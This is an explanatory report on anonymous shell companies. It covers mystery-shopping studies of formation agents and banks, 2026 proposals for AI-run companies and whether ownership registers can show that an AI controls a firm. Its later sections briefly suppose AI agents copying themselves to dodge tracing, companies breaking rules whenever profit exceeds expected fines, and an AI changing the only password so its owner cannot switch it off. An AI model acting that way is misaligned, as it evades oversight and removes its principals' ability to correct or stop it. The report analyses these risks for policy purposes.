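| Location of the agent | Asked for certified photo ID | Asked for no photo ID | Did not reply |
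|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 36.5% | 4.8% | 33.5% |
| Developing countries | 9.6% | 7.9% | 55.5% |
| OECD countries | 13–14% | 13.1% | 46.6% |

No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without requiring identification. The UK, Australia and Canada ranked near the bottom for compliance. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents. Firms in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, which sell the most companies to foreigners, were among the least compliant.

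Tax havens had been under pressure for a decade. FATF began publishing a blacklist in 2000, and being on it threatens the income of a small island that lives off selling companies. Several havens also license and inspect their agents, which the United States does not. Findley and colleagues argue that rich countries enforce the rules poorly because they are unwilling, not because they lack the means, since poorer countries did better. The results from tax havens support that argument more clearly than those from developing countries, where firms offered fewer companies without identification than OECD firms did but were also less likely to ask for certified documents.

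### What made agents more or less careful

The next table shows how the main versions of the email performed with firms outside the United States, plus a small number inside it.

| What the email added | Asked for no ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply | Average approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (comparison) | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% | 11.5 |
| FATF's rule requiring identification | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% | 11.2 |
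| The rule and possible penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% | 13.2 |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% | 16.6 |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 11.3 |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% | 18.5 |

In the corruption version, the email came from a consultant on government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea. FATF tells agents to examine such customers more closely, but he needed almost exactly as many emails as the Norwegian. More firms ignored him, and fewer asked for certified documents. Findley and colleagues suspect that warning signs deter only the careful firms.

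The terrorism version had a larger effect. Its sender was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. He received far fewer replies, and fewer offers to sell him a company without identification. But he would still have needed only 18 or 19 emails on average to get such an offer.

The researchers' figures only weakly support their conclusion that many agents can be bribed to break the rules. Offering extra money reduced requests for certified identification by more than chance would easily explain. But the number of firms willing to skip identification altogether also fell, though possibly by chance. An openly suspicious offer seems to have put some firms off replying.

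Mentioning FATF's rule in an email made no clear difference, even though about 70% of firms in a later survey did not know the international standard. This is weak evidence about official training, because here firms heard about the rule from a customer who wanted secrecy. When the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, the share of American firms that offered a company without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms presumably worry more about an agency that can audit them than about an international standard-setter.

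### What the emails cannot show

Customers in this experiment withdrew once a firm had listed its requirements, without buying a company, so a firm could in theory have asked for a passport later. Sharman had tested this in earlier work by following 45 firms to the final step, and he bought three companies in his own name, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the 45 firms changed its requirements during the process. The sample is small, but agents also told the researchers in interviews that changing requirements partway through would lose them customers.

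Silence is harder to interpret. A firm might ignore an email because it looks criminal, because the firm serves only local customers or because nobody reads the inbox. The team sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too, so most of them were probably not screening anyone. The reason for the silence doesn't affect the Dodgy Shopping Count, because the customer fails to get a company either way.

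The sample also left out agents who avoid publicity, and they may be less careful than firms with a website. Allred and colleagues think the results therefore understate the problem.

The experiment's most important limit is that it measured whether firms asked for identification, which a nominee like Joan Pell can supply. A firm that asked for a certified copy of her passport would count as fully compliant even if it never learned about Martin Reeve.

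The book opens with a real nominee of this kind. In December 2009 Thai special forces found 35 tons of North Korean weapons, bound for Iran, on a cargo plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand company called SP Trading had hired the plane, and its only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A formation agent had paid her $15 for each document she signed. She directed scores of other companies and apparently knew nothing about the weapons. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address. When the book came out, more than four years after the seizure, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

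### The second round and the banks

Between the two rounds, FATF tightened its standard, and the UK and the EU opened their ownership registers. The Dodgy Shopping Count went from 11 to 10, a slight worsening. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the change, because some firms had closed, others had opened, and the second search for agents was more thorough. A safer conclusion is that ten years of new rules produced no visible improvement in the behaviour the experiment measured.

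That doesn't prove the registers failed. An agent could fail to ask for a passport while the company still declared its owner truthfully to Companies House, and the experiment would record only the missing passport. But the British register did not ask for proof either, so a customer who lied could get past both the agent and the register.

The team also wrote to banks, because a shell company is much more useful with an account. This time the researchers used real customers. They formed a dozen companies in places including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Bangladesh, and asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), a draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that 22.7% of more than 15,000 emails received a reply.

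The published study, summarised in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024), found that banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike, though some risks made a small difference. Banks were no more receptive to a company with $30 million in revenue than to one with $500,000, which is hard to explain if they were knowingly taking risks for profit. The researchers think it more likely that staff follow a fixed routine for every new customer.

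Research assistants wrote these emails for companies they did not own, so the banks had a reason to ask whose identity they were checking. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies requesting identification, from banks and agents together, did not specify that it had to be the real owner's. At those firms, Pell's passport might have been enough even if she had never claimed to own anything. This result weakens the US Treasury's argument for exempting American companies from reporting, which relies partly on bank checks.

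The second round's figures run to October 2021, before several of the largest changes to the rules. In the UK, a careless agent can no longer register a company for an entirely anonymous customer, because every director must first have a verified identity. The United States has instead loosened its rules by exempting domestic companies from reporting their owners. In October 2026, the US government's audit office, the GAO, still warned in *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes* that criminals disguise who owns a company to launder money or obtain federal funds.

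### Why one willing agent is enough

If 75% of agents refuse an improper request and each decides independently, the chance that ten agents all refuse is 0.75^10, or about 6%. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore about 94%. The table shows the same calculation for higher refusal rates.

| Share of agents who refuse | At least one of 10 accepts | At least one of 100 accepts |
|---|---|---|
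| 75% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

In the first round, 8.7% of approaches produced an offer that didn't require the customer to provide identification. At that rate, a customer who sent ten emails would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one such offer, and a customer who sent thirty would have about a 93% chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a customer has little reason to stop at ten.

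A rule that thousands of separate firms enforce is therefore much weaker than the average firm's compliance suggests. To keep a customer who tried 3,700 agents below a 5% chance of success, each agent could make no more than about one mistake in 72,000 requests, and no profession is that reliable. Supervisors would achieve more by finding and closing the worst firms than by making good ones slightly better. This is also a reason to watch the higher-risk authorised corporate service providers (ACSPs) in the UK.

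The calculation changes if refusals are correlated, meaning that a customer whom one agent refuses is more likely to be refused by the next. Suppose that half of all improper customers are on a shared warning list and every agent refuses them, while agents refuse the other half 50% of the time. The average refusal rate is still 75%, but the chance of success in ten attempts falls from 94% to about 50%. If all agents made the same decision about each customer, the chance would be 25% regardless of the number of attempts. A central registrar that can reject filings has a similar effect, because the customer faces the same registrar whichever agent they use.

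Correlation within a country helps less, because a customer refused by every agent in Jersey can write to agents in Wyoming instead, unless he specifically needs a Jersey company. Acceptances can be correlated too, since agents who ask only for a passport will all accept the same nominee.

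## Proposed companies run by AI and the humans they would name

For more than ten years, some legal scholars have argued that American law already lets a company operate with no human owner or manager. In 2026 a US state, the president of Argentina and two groups of researchers proposed rules for AI-run companies, meaning companies in which an AI system makes the decisions, whoever is listed as owner or manager. Under most of these proposals, a human would still be on record. The proposals differ in who that human is, who checks, and how much would go wrong if the human were a nominee.

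### A company with no members

When an AI system causes harm today, courts look for the person or company behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as responsible for its own actions. This approach assumes that every company can eventually be traced to humans whom the law can punish.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to break that connection in a 2015 article. His method uses an LLC because its operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, can put almost anything in charge of its decisions. A Delaware corporation must have human directors. The founder forms an LLC as its only member, the equivalent of a shareholder, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the decisions of a particular piece of software, and then resigns without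 appointing a new member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, and it is controlled by software that is not itself a legal person.

The main legal objection is that LLC laws are written for companies with owners. Many states dissolve an LLC that goes without a member for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern's method works only if the operating agreement can override that rule, and a court might well decide that legislators never meant to allow that. But the founder could avoid this problem by remaining a member and doing nothing. The software would still make the decisions, and anyone who looked up the company would find, at most, an ordinary human owner.

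Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in the 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities* that software could control a company, and wanted governments to ban such companies. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), LoPucki expected them to be useful mostly for crime and feared that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. LoPucki also pointed out that American governments don't know who controls the companies they register. Officials enforcing a ban therefore could not tell which companies to close.

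*Human Indignity* (2018) adds the possibility of a disposable company, which another company creates to carry out a single goal, legal or not. The disposable company then ceases to exist, leaving nobody to hold responsible. Human fraudsters already do something similar with the companies that Graham Barrow described to MPs, which empty an overdraft and are finished within a day. An AI system would only need to repeat this technique more cheaply.

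John Nay, the founder of the AI company Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes legal personality for AI systems and is developing a pilot that uses ordinary EU limited companies. From July 2027 such a company would have to list its beneficial owner or, if it had none, its senior managers.

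### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

AI agents already manage real businesses. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an agent called Luna decides what to stock and what to charge, and hires staff. Delaware may soon offer a type of company designed for such agents.

A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member. It could own property and appear in court in its own name, but it could not be a bank. Bayern's route would not work for an AIC, because the company would dissolve if it had no member, and the operating agreement could not change that. An AIC could not be the member of another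 AIC, but an ordinary Delaware LLC could, and the state doesn't know who owns such LLCs.

In general, an AIC's member can be a human or a Delaware company. During the trial, only Delaware companies and similar bodies could apply, because the draft's definition of an eligible applicant excludes individuals, so every AIC in the trial would belong to another company. The certificate that creates the AIC contains its name, member, registered office, registered agent and purpose, and a declaration that an AI agent manages it. The draft prohibits any other information in the certificate, so an applicant could not name its own owners there.

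Suppose Martin Reeve had formed Tarn Street as a Delaware LLC and entered it in the trial, with Joan Pell as its contact. The AIC's certificate would name Tarn Street, and Tarn Street's own file might name only its registered agent. The federal register would name nobody, because the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. If Reeve later sold Tarn Street, the AIC's certificate would still be correct. The draft makes the transfer of an AIC void until the state has the new member's name on file, but that rule doesn't cover a sale of the company that owns the AIC.

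A committee would decide who could take part. Its ten voting members would include Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Chief Justice, and it would normally have 30 days to decide. Applicants would have to describe their test, show that they had enough capital, explain how they would stop the AI agent in an emergency and disclose any convictions or lawsuits involving them or their key staff. They would not have to say who owns them unless the committee added that question to the form. Registered agents would also have to follow any state rules on verifying their contacts' identities, and Pell would pass that check, as she passes the British one.

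The certificate would be public but the application would not, though officials could share the application with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC in the trial would have to tell them the name and contact details of the company that owns it, the date the test ends and how to complain. Its customers would all be organisations, because the draft does not let participants test their services on individuals.

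The draft relies more on the AIC having money available than on finding its owner. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital for each AIC. Its member would have to make up any shortfall, and creditors could enforce that duty. While the AIC had enough capital, its member would not be liable for its debts unless the member had used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or had let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

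Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and that a recognised legal form gives victims a defined target for their claims. Without one, they expect AI businesses to move offshore, out of reach of any court. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that both authors have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez, as Secretary of State, would run the trial, and Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework.

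Their argument is reasonable for victims, since the capital is there to pay them. It is weaker for investigators, because their target is a company owned by another company. This may not matter much in a small trial, where the committee can question any applicant it doubts. But if Delaware later opened the AIC to everyone and dropped the committee, the certificate would be the main record, and the weakness would matter a great deal.

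Delaware is some way from that. According to Delaware News, legislators asked the state's AI Commission to prepare a law. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. But on 19 November 2026 Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly, where it would need three-fifths of each house. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire after three years unless legislators extended it.

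### Argentina's non-human corporations

In June 2026, President Javier Milei proposed a category of "non-human corporation" for Argentina in which human shareholders would be optional. A Delaware AIC always has a member above it, even if that member is a shell company, but an Argentine non-human corporation might have nobody above it.

Milei's main argument is historical. Weeks's *An AI for a CEO?* recounts an op-ed in which Milei praises the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, for giving the world limited liability. Investors who could lose only what they had put in were willing to back risky ventures. This is a good reason to let people invest in AI-run companies without risking their homes, but an ordinary company already allows that. It does not explain why a company should have no human investors, since nobody's savings would then need protection. Limited liability would then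 mainly benefit people who set up the software or financed it in another way, such as with a loan.

FATF's fallback of recording a senior manager when nobody qualifies as the owner also wouldn't work for a company like this, because the manager would be an AI system. A human who could retrain the software or switch it off might still count as the beneficial owner under the control test. But an investigator would have no shareholder list to start from, and would have to rely on this person having come forward or left a trail of payments.

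The debate over the proposal has mostly been about power and liability, not who would check such a company's records or have access to them. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that a country granting AIs legal personality could become an "AI state" where non-human corporations in effect rule the population. The column replies that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, because they pursue profit whatever the damage to people. That is partly true, but shareholders can replace an ordinary company's directors, and a court can question those directors about what they knew. The proposal would make human shareholders optional, so a company could have no human able to replace its directors.

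Victims could also go unpaid. Envisioning's *non human corporation*, a short reference entry, lists as an open question whether limited liability means anything when the AI agent has no balance sheet of its own. Delaware's draft addresses this with a capital requirement.

### The A-corp and its digital certificates

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want AI systems to run companies, but only companies with human owners on record. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a response to the difficulty of finding the human responsible for something an AI did and of identifying which AI did it. Identifying the AI is hard when a system can copy itself, pass work to other companies' models and then delete the copies.

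Anyone forming an A-corp would have to disclose its owners. A change of owner would take effect only once it was entered in a public record, as with land. The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that lets software sign messages with signatures outsiders can check but not forge. Every act of the company would have to carry a digital certificate based on such keys, and an act without one would not legally count as the company's.

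The AI manager could issue weaker permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. In one example, an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A national registry would hold the public keys that match the private keys, so a bank could check a signature in milliseconds. Web browsers already check websites' identities in much the same way.

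If a copy broke into a neighbour's network, an investigator could trace the break-in to a token, the token to the manager's key, the key to the A-corp and the A-corp to its registered owner. Cryptography supports every step except the last, which depends on information that somebody gave the registry.

Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide behind layers of companies, and they propose civil and criminal penalties for presenting fraudulent credentials. But they do not discuss nominee owners. If Pell registered as the owner of an A-corp, its credentials would be genuine. The certificates would prove that her company had acted but would contain nothing about Reeve. Arbel and colleagues cite the Corporate Transparency Act as a law that requires identifiable owners, though they acknowledge in a footnote that American companies are now exempt from it. They compare A-corp checks to banks' customer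 checks, but they do not make anyone responsible for verifying ownership.

Arbel and colleagues also leave unclear how easily outsiders could see the owner's name. They describe a transparent system that publicly connects AI actions to known humans. But in everyday transactions the other party would see only the A-corp's credential, and investigators could obtain the owner's name if they needed it. They compare this to a shop that accepts a bank card while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder. This protects the privacy of honest owners, but if the registry worked the same way, journalists could not search it for one person who owned 500 A-corps.

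A false owner would do less harm to the other half of the plan, which punishes the A-corp itself. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If a court can take these away when the system breaks the law, the system has a reason to obey, even if it has no respect for the law and the A-corp's registered owner is false. This assumes that the AI plans ahead and that the A-corp has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues think governments will need this kind of pressure anyway, because no human can follow everything a capable agent does, and a human owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

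The human half is much weaker when the owner is a nominee. Owners would have limited liability, so they would normally lose only their stake. Courts could take more if owners had underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. Pell has no real stake and gives no orders, so a court could take little from her and might find little to blame her for.

The A-corp is an academic proposal, not a bill. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which use software rules in place of ordinary management, and Arbel and colleagues see the A-corp as a modest step beyond those laws. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they propose that AI agents that take economically significant actions would eventually have to act through an A-corp, and that businesses would have to check the agents' credentials. They answer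 LoPucki by arguing that a large country could make offshore companies comply by controlling access to its markets and to computing power.

### A human with real control

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, oppose software-controlled companies. On 2 December 2026 they published *The Rights Monster*, in which they conclude that current AI systems do not qualify for legal personality. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, describes the paper as a detailed examination of the question.

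They object to "machine corporations", or M-corps, because nobody can go to prison. According to Markovic, they argue that such a company would break a rule whenever the expected profit was greater than the expected fine. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $1 million and that regulators have a 10% chance of catching the company and fining it $5 million. The expected fine is 0.10 × $5 million = $500,000, so the company would break the rule. A human manager would also have to consider the chance of prison. That chance matters for serious crimes, but less for offences that usually lead only to fines, such as failing to report a British company's owners.

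Hoel and Aguirre also worry about how many companies one person could form. In one scenario, someone registers thousands of M-corps in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and does business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one company, the group files court challenges, moves assets to the others and forms new companies to hold them. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but that depends on the amounts. Under the Delaware draft, a thousand AICs would owe $1 million a year in tax, in addition to each one's minimum capital. Forming a thousand ordinary British companies online costs £100,000, because the fee doubled to £100 each in February 2026.

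Intent would also be hard to prove. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees meant to do, and evidence of an AI system's intentions could lie in reasoning logs that fill millions or billions of documents. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would partly avoid this problem by presuming that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and ban AI reasoning that humans cannot read.

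Their central proposal is to bar companies from forming or doing business in a country unless a human whom the authorities can identify really controls the company and answers for its actions. They would add a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, with an identifier like a car's number plate. They suggest that FATF could update its standards so that banks refuse M-corps as customers.

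Requiring "real control" rules out Pell in principle, as the definition of a beneficial owner already does, but the requirement is hard to enforce. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human, or how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. The problem of paid stand-ins is serious because they already exist, like the ghost directors whom the BBC found fronting British shops. If the police arrested one, the person or system giving the orders could hire another.

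Hoel and Aguirre disagree with Arbel and colleagues partly about what a human can control. An A-corp's owner could take out its money and close it, and the member of a Delaware AIC could replace or retrain its AI agent. Hoel and Aguirre might accept a human with those powers who actually supervised the company. Arbel and colleagues doubt that close supervision is practical, since people use an agent to avoid reviewing every decision. If that doubt is justified, even an honest owner may be accountable for a company they cannot really control, and the law would have to punish the company as well.

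California has a narrower rule that avoids some of this argument. Since January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used has been barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own. The claimant doesn't have to show who owns a company, but still needs to find someone who developed, modified or used the system.

### If the named human is a nominee

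The proposals would suffer to very different degrees from a false ownership record.

| Proposal | Human on record | What would still work with a nominee | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's company with no members | None after the founder leaves | Claims against the company's assets | There is no owner to pursue in any case |
| Delaware AIC | In the trial, a contact for the company that owns it | Claims against its capital; the committee's power to close it | Finding the people behind the owning company |
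| Argentine non-human corporation | Optional shareholders | Claims against the company's assets | Finding the humans behind it |
| A-corp | Disclosed owners | Tracing an act to the company; taking its assets | Tracing the company to the human responsible |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | A human with real control | Fines on the company; limits on its bank access if the bank sees through the nominee | Punishing the person who makes the decisions |

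Hoel and Aguirre's rule depends most on a truthful record, because its main advantage over the others is the threat of personal punishment. The A-corp needs one for half of its purpose. Delaware's trial depends less on one, if the committee does its job and the capital is large enough. Bayern's company and an Argentine corporation without shareholders hardly depend on one, but only because they have no human owner who can be held responsible.

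Capital can make up for the lack of a truthful record only up to the amount set aside. If an AIC with $1 million causes $5 million of damage, its victims must find somebody else to pay the other $4 million. They could ask a court to make the owning company pay if it had allowed the fraud or left the AIC short of money. If that company had moved its assets elsewhere, the victims would need to know who was behind it.

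## Whether a register could show that an AI controls a company

Even if an AI system makes all of a company's decisions, no register in the UK, the EU or the United States could name it as the beneficial owner, because all three define a beneficial owner as a human. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) gives the EU definition as "any natural person who ultimately owns or controls" a company or similar body. The American definition, reproduced in Dorsey's *FinCEN Issues Final Regulations* (2022), covers "any individual" who meets its tests.

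In the UK, a person with significant control is "by definition an individual", according to the government's guide for owners, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025). The guide lists a few exceptions, which go on the register as if they were people: governments, international organisations and offices such as the Archbishop of Canterbury. Parliament can therefore add kinds of controller that aren't human, but it has not added AI systems. An AI can't appear as an owning company either, because it is not a legal entity.

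### What three AI-run companies would file

Suppose Martin Reeve holds every share in Tarn Street in his own name. He has given an AI agent access to the bank account and full discretion over the flat, and he hasn't looked at the accounts for a year. If Tarn Street were a British or EU company, it would name Reeve as its owner. If it were American, it would report nobody to FinCEN, and state law would rarely require it to report an owner. New York is the only state with its own ownership reporting law, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026), and that law doesn't cover American companies either.

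These filings would all be correct, but none would mention the AI. A British company would not have to consider how Reeve exercises control, because it can skip the test of "significant influence or control" for anyone who already qualifies through shares or votes.

Now suppose Joan Pell holds the shares, is the only director and is paid £1,000 a year to do whatever an AI agent tells her. The correct filing depends on whether a human is using the AI. If Reeve set up the agent and takes the rent, he is the beneficial owner and the AI only passes on his wishes. An entry naming Pell as the beneficial owner would be false, just as it was when Reeve gave her orders himself.

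If there is no such human, the rules on nominees cannot attribute Pell's shares to anyone else. UK law treats voting rights as belonging to the person who controls them. The EU regulation defines a formal nominee arrangement as one in which a natural person or legal entity gives the instructions. American law excludes people who act as nominees for another person from its definition of beneficial owner. An AI system is not a person under any of these rules, so Pell would probably count as the owner of her shares. The company could then name her on the register without breaking the rules, and readers of the register would take her for the person in charge.

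A court might decide otherwise, since under FATF's standard holding shares as a nominee never makes someone a beneficial owner. On that view, nobody would qualify. The gap is clearest in the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control”* (2026), under which a human outside the board who regularly directed it, as the AI directs Pell, would be a PSC. The firm that supplies the AI normally would not be, because the guidance excludes suppliers who deal with a company under an ordinary commercial agreement.

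A company might also have no human owner, like the ones that Bayern described and Milei proposed. In the UK, it would have to take reasonable steps to find an owner. If it concluded that nobody qualified, it would have 14 days to tell Companies House, according to the version of the UK government's *Register of People with Significant Control* for companies. Its public record would still list a human director, because a British company must have at least one, but would not present that person as an owner.

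An EU company would file the statement and the list of senior managers that the 2024 rules require when nobody qualifies as a beneficial owner. Only humans count as senior managers. If software did all the managing, the list might contain only one director, who signs the documents the law requires. For foundations, however, the EU always counts founders and board members as beneficial owners. A foundation run by an AI would therefore have human names on the register even if its founder had lost interest years ago.

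The table assumes that Reeve and Pell are British, that no human is using the AI that instructs Pell, and that no special exemption applies.

| Who is behind the company | UK | EU, from July 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeve owns it and an AI runs it | Reeve, as PSC | Reeve, as beneficial owner | American company: nothing. Foreign company registered in a state: Reeve |
| Pell holds the shares and obeys an AI | Probably Pell, as PSC | Probably Pell, as beneficial owner; if the company admits doubt, a statement and Pell as senior manager | American company: nothing. Foreign company: probably Pell |
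| No human owns it | A statement that nobody qualifies; a human director in a separate entry | A statement that nobody qualifies, with reasons, and any human senior managers | American company: nothing. Foreign company: any senior officers who are not American |

No cell mentions the AI. An entry that lists Pell as the person in control is false in substance, even if the law permits it. The entries that name Reeve, list a manager or state that nobody qualifies are accurate, but they would look the same if no AI were involved.

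The false entry may be more useful to an investigator than a statement that nobody qualifies, because Pell is a person who can be questioned. Such a statement could prompt questions too, but many ordinary British companies file one, and it looks the same whether a company has five equal shareholders or none. The EU version is better because the company must give its reasons. That explanation is the only place in the three systems where a truthful company would have cause to mention that software runs it, but journalists have no right to see it.

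### Whether the power to dismiss an AI is control

Reeve could reply that he is in control because he can dismiss the AI whenever he likes. The law largely supports him. Under the UK guidance, a right to exercise significant influence or control counts whether or not the person uses it. One of the guidance's examples is an absolute right to appoint or remove the chief executive. The EU regulation defines control as the "possibility" of exercising influence and imposing decisions. Shareholders in ordinary companies can leave managers alone for years and still be owners. A power of removal was also part of the case for listing Babiš as an owner of Agrofert.

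Andres Knobel, who also co-wrote the 2025 analysis of the UK register, is less convinced. In Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), he accepts that a human controls a company whose software follows fixed instructions, such as buying gold whenever the price falls below a set level. But he argues that a founder who has no technical background and has only paid for a highly autonomous AI has no actual influence over the company's decisions. The law might still treat the founder as the beneficial owner because they hold the shares.

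This goes too far if the founder can still switch the AI off. Owners can't predict everything a human manager will do either. Knobel's point is stronger where the power to dismiss the AI exists only on paper. The UK guidance allows for this, because a right counts only if using it would produce real influence or control. For his right to count, Reeve would need to be able to take back the bank account and know enough about the business to tell when he should. If the AI had changed the only password, the right to dismiss it would give him little control. Also, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, many instances of the same model can run at once, so stopping one would not necessarily stop the others.

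Reeve's argument also has the awkward consequence that Pell, as the only shareholder and director, can dismiss the AI too. She had little power against Reeve because he had her undated resignation and her signed promise, which he could take to court. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not sue her or hold a power of attorney in its own name. If she stopped obeying it, she would lose £1,000 a year but keep a flat. An AI's nominee may therefore have more real power than a human's nominee, if she understands what she is signing. Someone who fronts 50 companies, as one of the paid shop directors did, probably doesn't understand what they are signing.

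There is a decent case for naming a human who could stop the AI, because the authorities would then have someone to hold responsible. But the register entry would be the same whether Reeve read every invoice or ignored the company entirely.

Knobel proposes counting as a beneficial owner anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia's definition already includes a right to dividends. Knobel's proposal would help if someone asked an AI to make money and it set up companies that paid that person the profits but gave them no shares. But the proposal needs a threshold, because Pell benefits from her fee and every supplier benefits from being paid. The EU regulation already sets one by treating a right to 25% or more of the profits as an ownership interest.

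A benefits test would also fail if no human took the money. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. The newsletter would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared. Fagan adds that an AI agent could spend its income on server fees and on improving itself. An investigator looking for the person who received the profits would find ordinary payments to a hosting company.

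### Evidence outside the register

Knobel acknowledges that a benefits test would require registrars to collect details of assets, bank accounts and dividends. Investigators could use some of the same information to look for an AI that does not appear in any filing.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person named at many companies | Registrars, though not for most American companies | Someone who cannot really be running them all | Nominees with one company each |
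| Many companies at one address | Registrars, formation agents, mail-forwarding firms | Companies with a common organiser | Companies at separate addresses |
| Bank mandates and account activity | The company's bank | Who may move the money, and activity that does not fit that person | An AI that uses the authorised person's login |
| Payments for computing | The bank, the computing provider | Heavy use of AI by a company with no staff | Computing that somebody else pays for or runs at home |
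| Instructions and AI logs | The nominee, the messaging service, the AI provider | Who or what gives the orders | Deleted messages and models that run on private machines |
| AI agent identifiers | The identifier's issuer and businesses that deal with the agent | That an agent acted, and who its declared owner is | Agents with no identifier and false owners |

The patterns in the first two rows are the easiest to search for, at least in the UK, where each verified person now has a single code. But most owners on the UK register are linked to only one company, so an AI's nominee might not stand out. Business centres also routinely produce innocent clusters, and a cluster can't show whether a human or an AI is behind the nominee.

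The UK guide tells companies to check whether shareholders' voting patterns suggest that some are acting together, and to ask suspected nominees whose interests they represent. Companies can also question lawyers, accountants, banks and relatives who may know. Anyone who receives a formal request for this information has a month to reply, and ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. These powers are useful in a company with several shareholders, because an honest shareholder may want to know who is directing the others. At Tarn Street, however, Pell would have to use them to investigate herself.

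American banks still have to ask who owns their company customers, as Bisanz and colleagues note. But the beneficial owner they ask for is a human, so Pell would give her own name.

The account history is more promising. If Pell is 74 and rarely goes online, 300 payments between midnight and dawn would be odd. But they would show only that software operates the account, as it does at many ordinary businesses that automate their invoices. To show that the software makes the decisions, an investigator would need to know whether a human sets its limits or reviews what it does.

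**Computing bills.** Spending £3,000 a month on AI services would be unusual for a company that owns one flat but normal for a software company, so the payment is informative only when compared with the company's business. The bank knows the amount and the payee. The provider may also know how much computing the customer used and when, but it may not know which company the work was for, since another customer could be paying.

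Fagan would also take the software's location into account. If untraceable AI is on a server that only one person uses, he would assign it to that person. If it is on a large provider's shared servers, the first person to gain access to it and take custody of it would become the owner. This second rule might be an efficient way to give ownerless software a new owner, but it would not reveal who had controlled it before.

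**Instructions.** The AI system's logs are the nearest equivalent to the papers in Reeve's desk. If a provider had kept them, they could show the original request, the orders to Pell and whether any human had intervened. They would be much better evidence than a computing bill. But an investigator would first have to know which provider and account to ask about, and a model that runs on a private machine may leave no logs with any provider.

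Questioning Pell might not settle the matter, because she could hand over the messages she received and still not know whether a human or an AI had written them.

### Identifiers for AI agents

In 2024 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and co-authors proposed identifiers that would tell people when they are dealing with an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes later proposals to make them resemble business registrations. It points out that an identifier alone shows only that an agent took part in something. An investigator also needs a record that connects the agent to a legal person to find out who is answerable.

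Arbel and colleagues call this connection "thin" identity, and use "thick" identity for telling one AI agent from another. An investigator needs thin identity to find the human responsible for a company, while thick identity would help show whether the same agent ran 40 companies.

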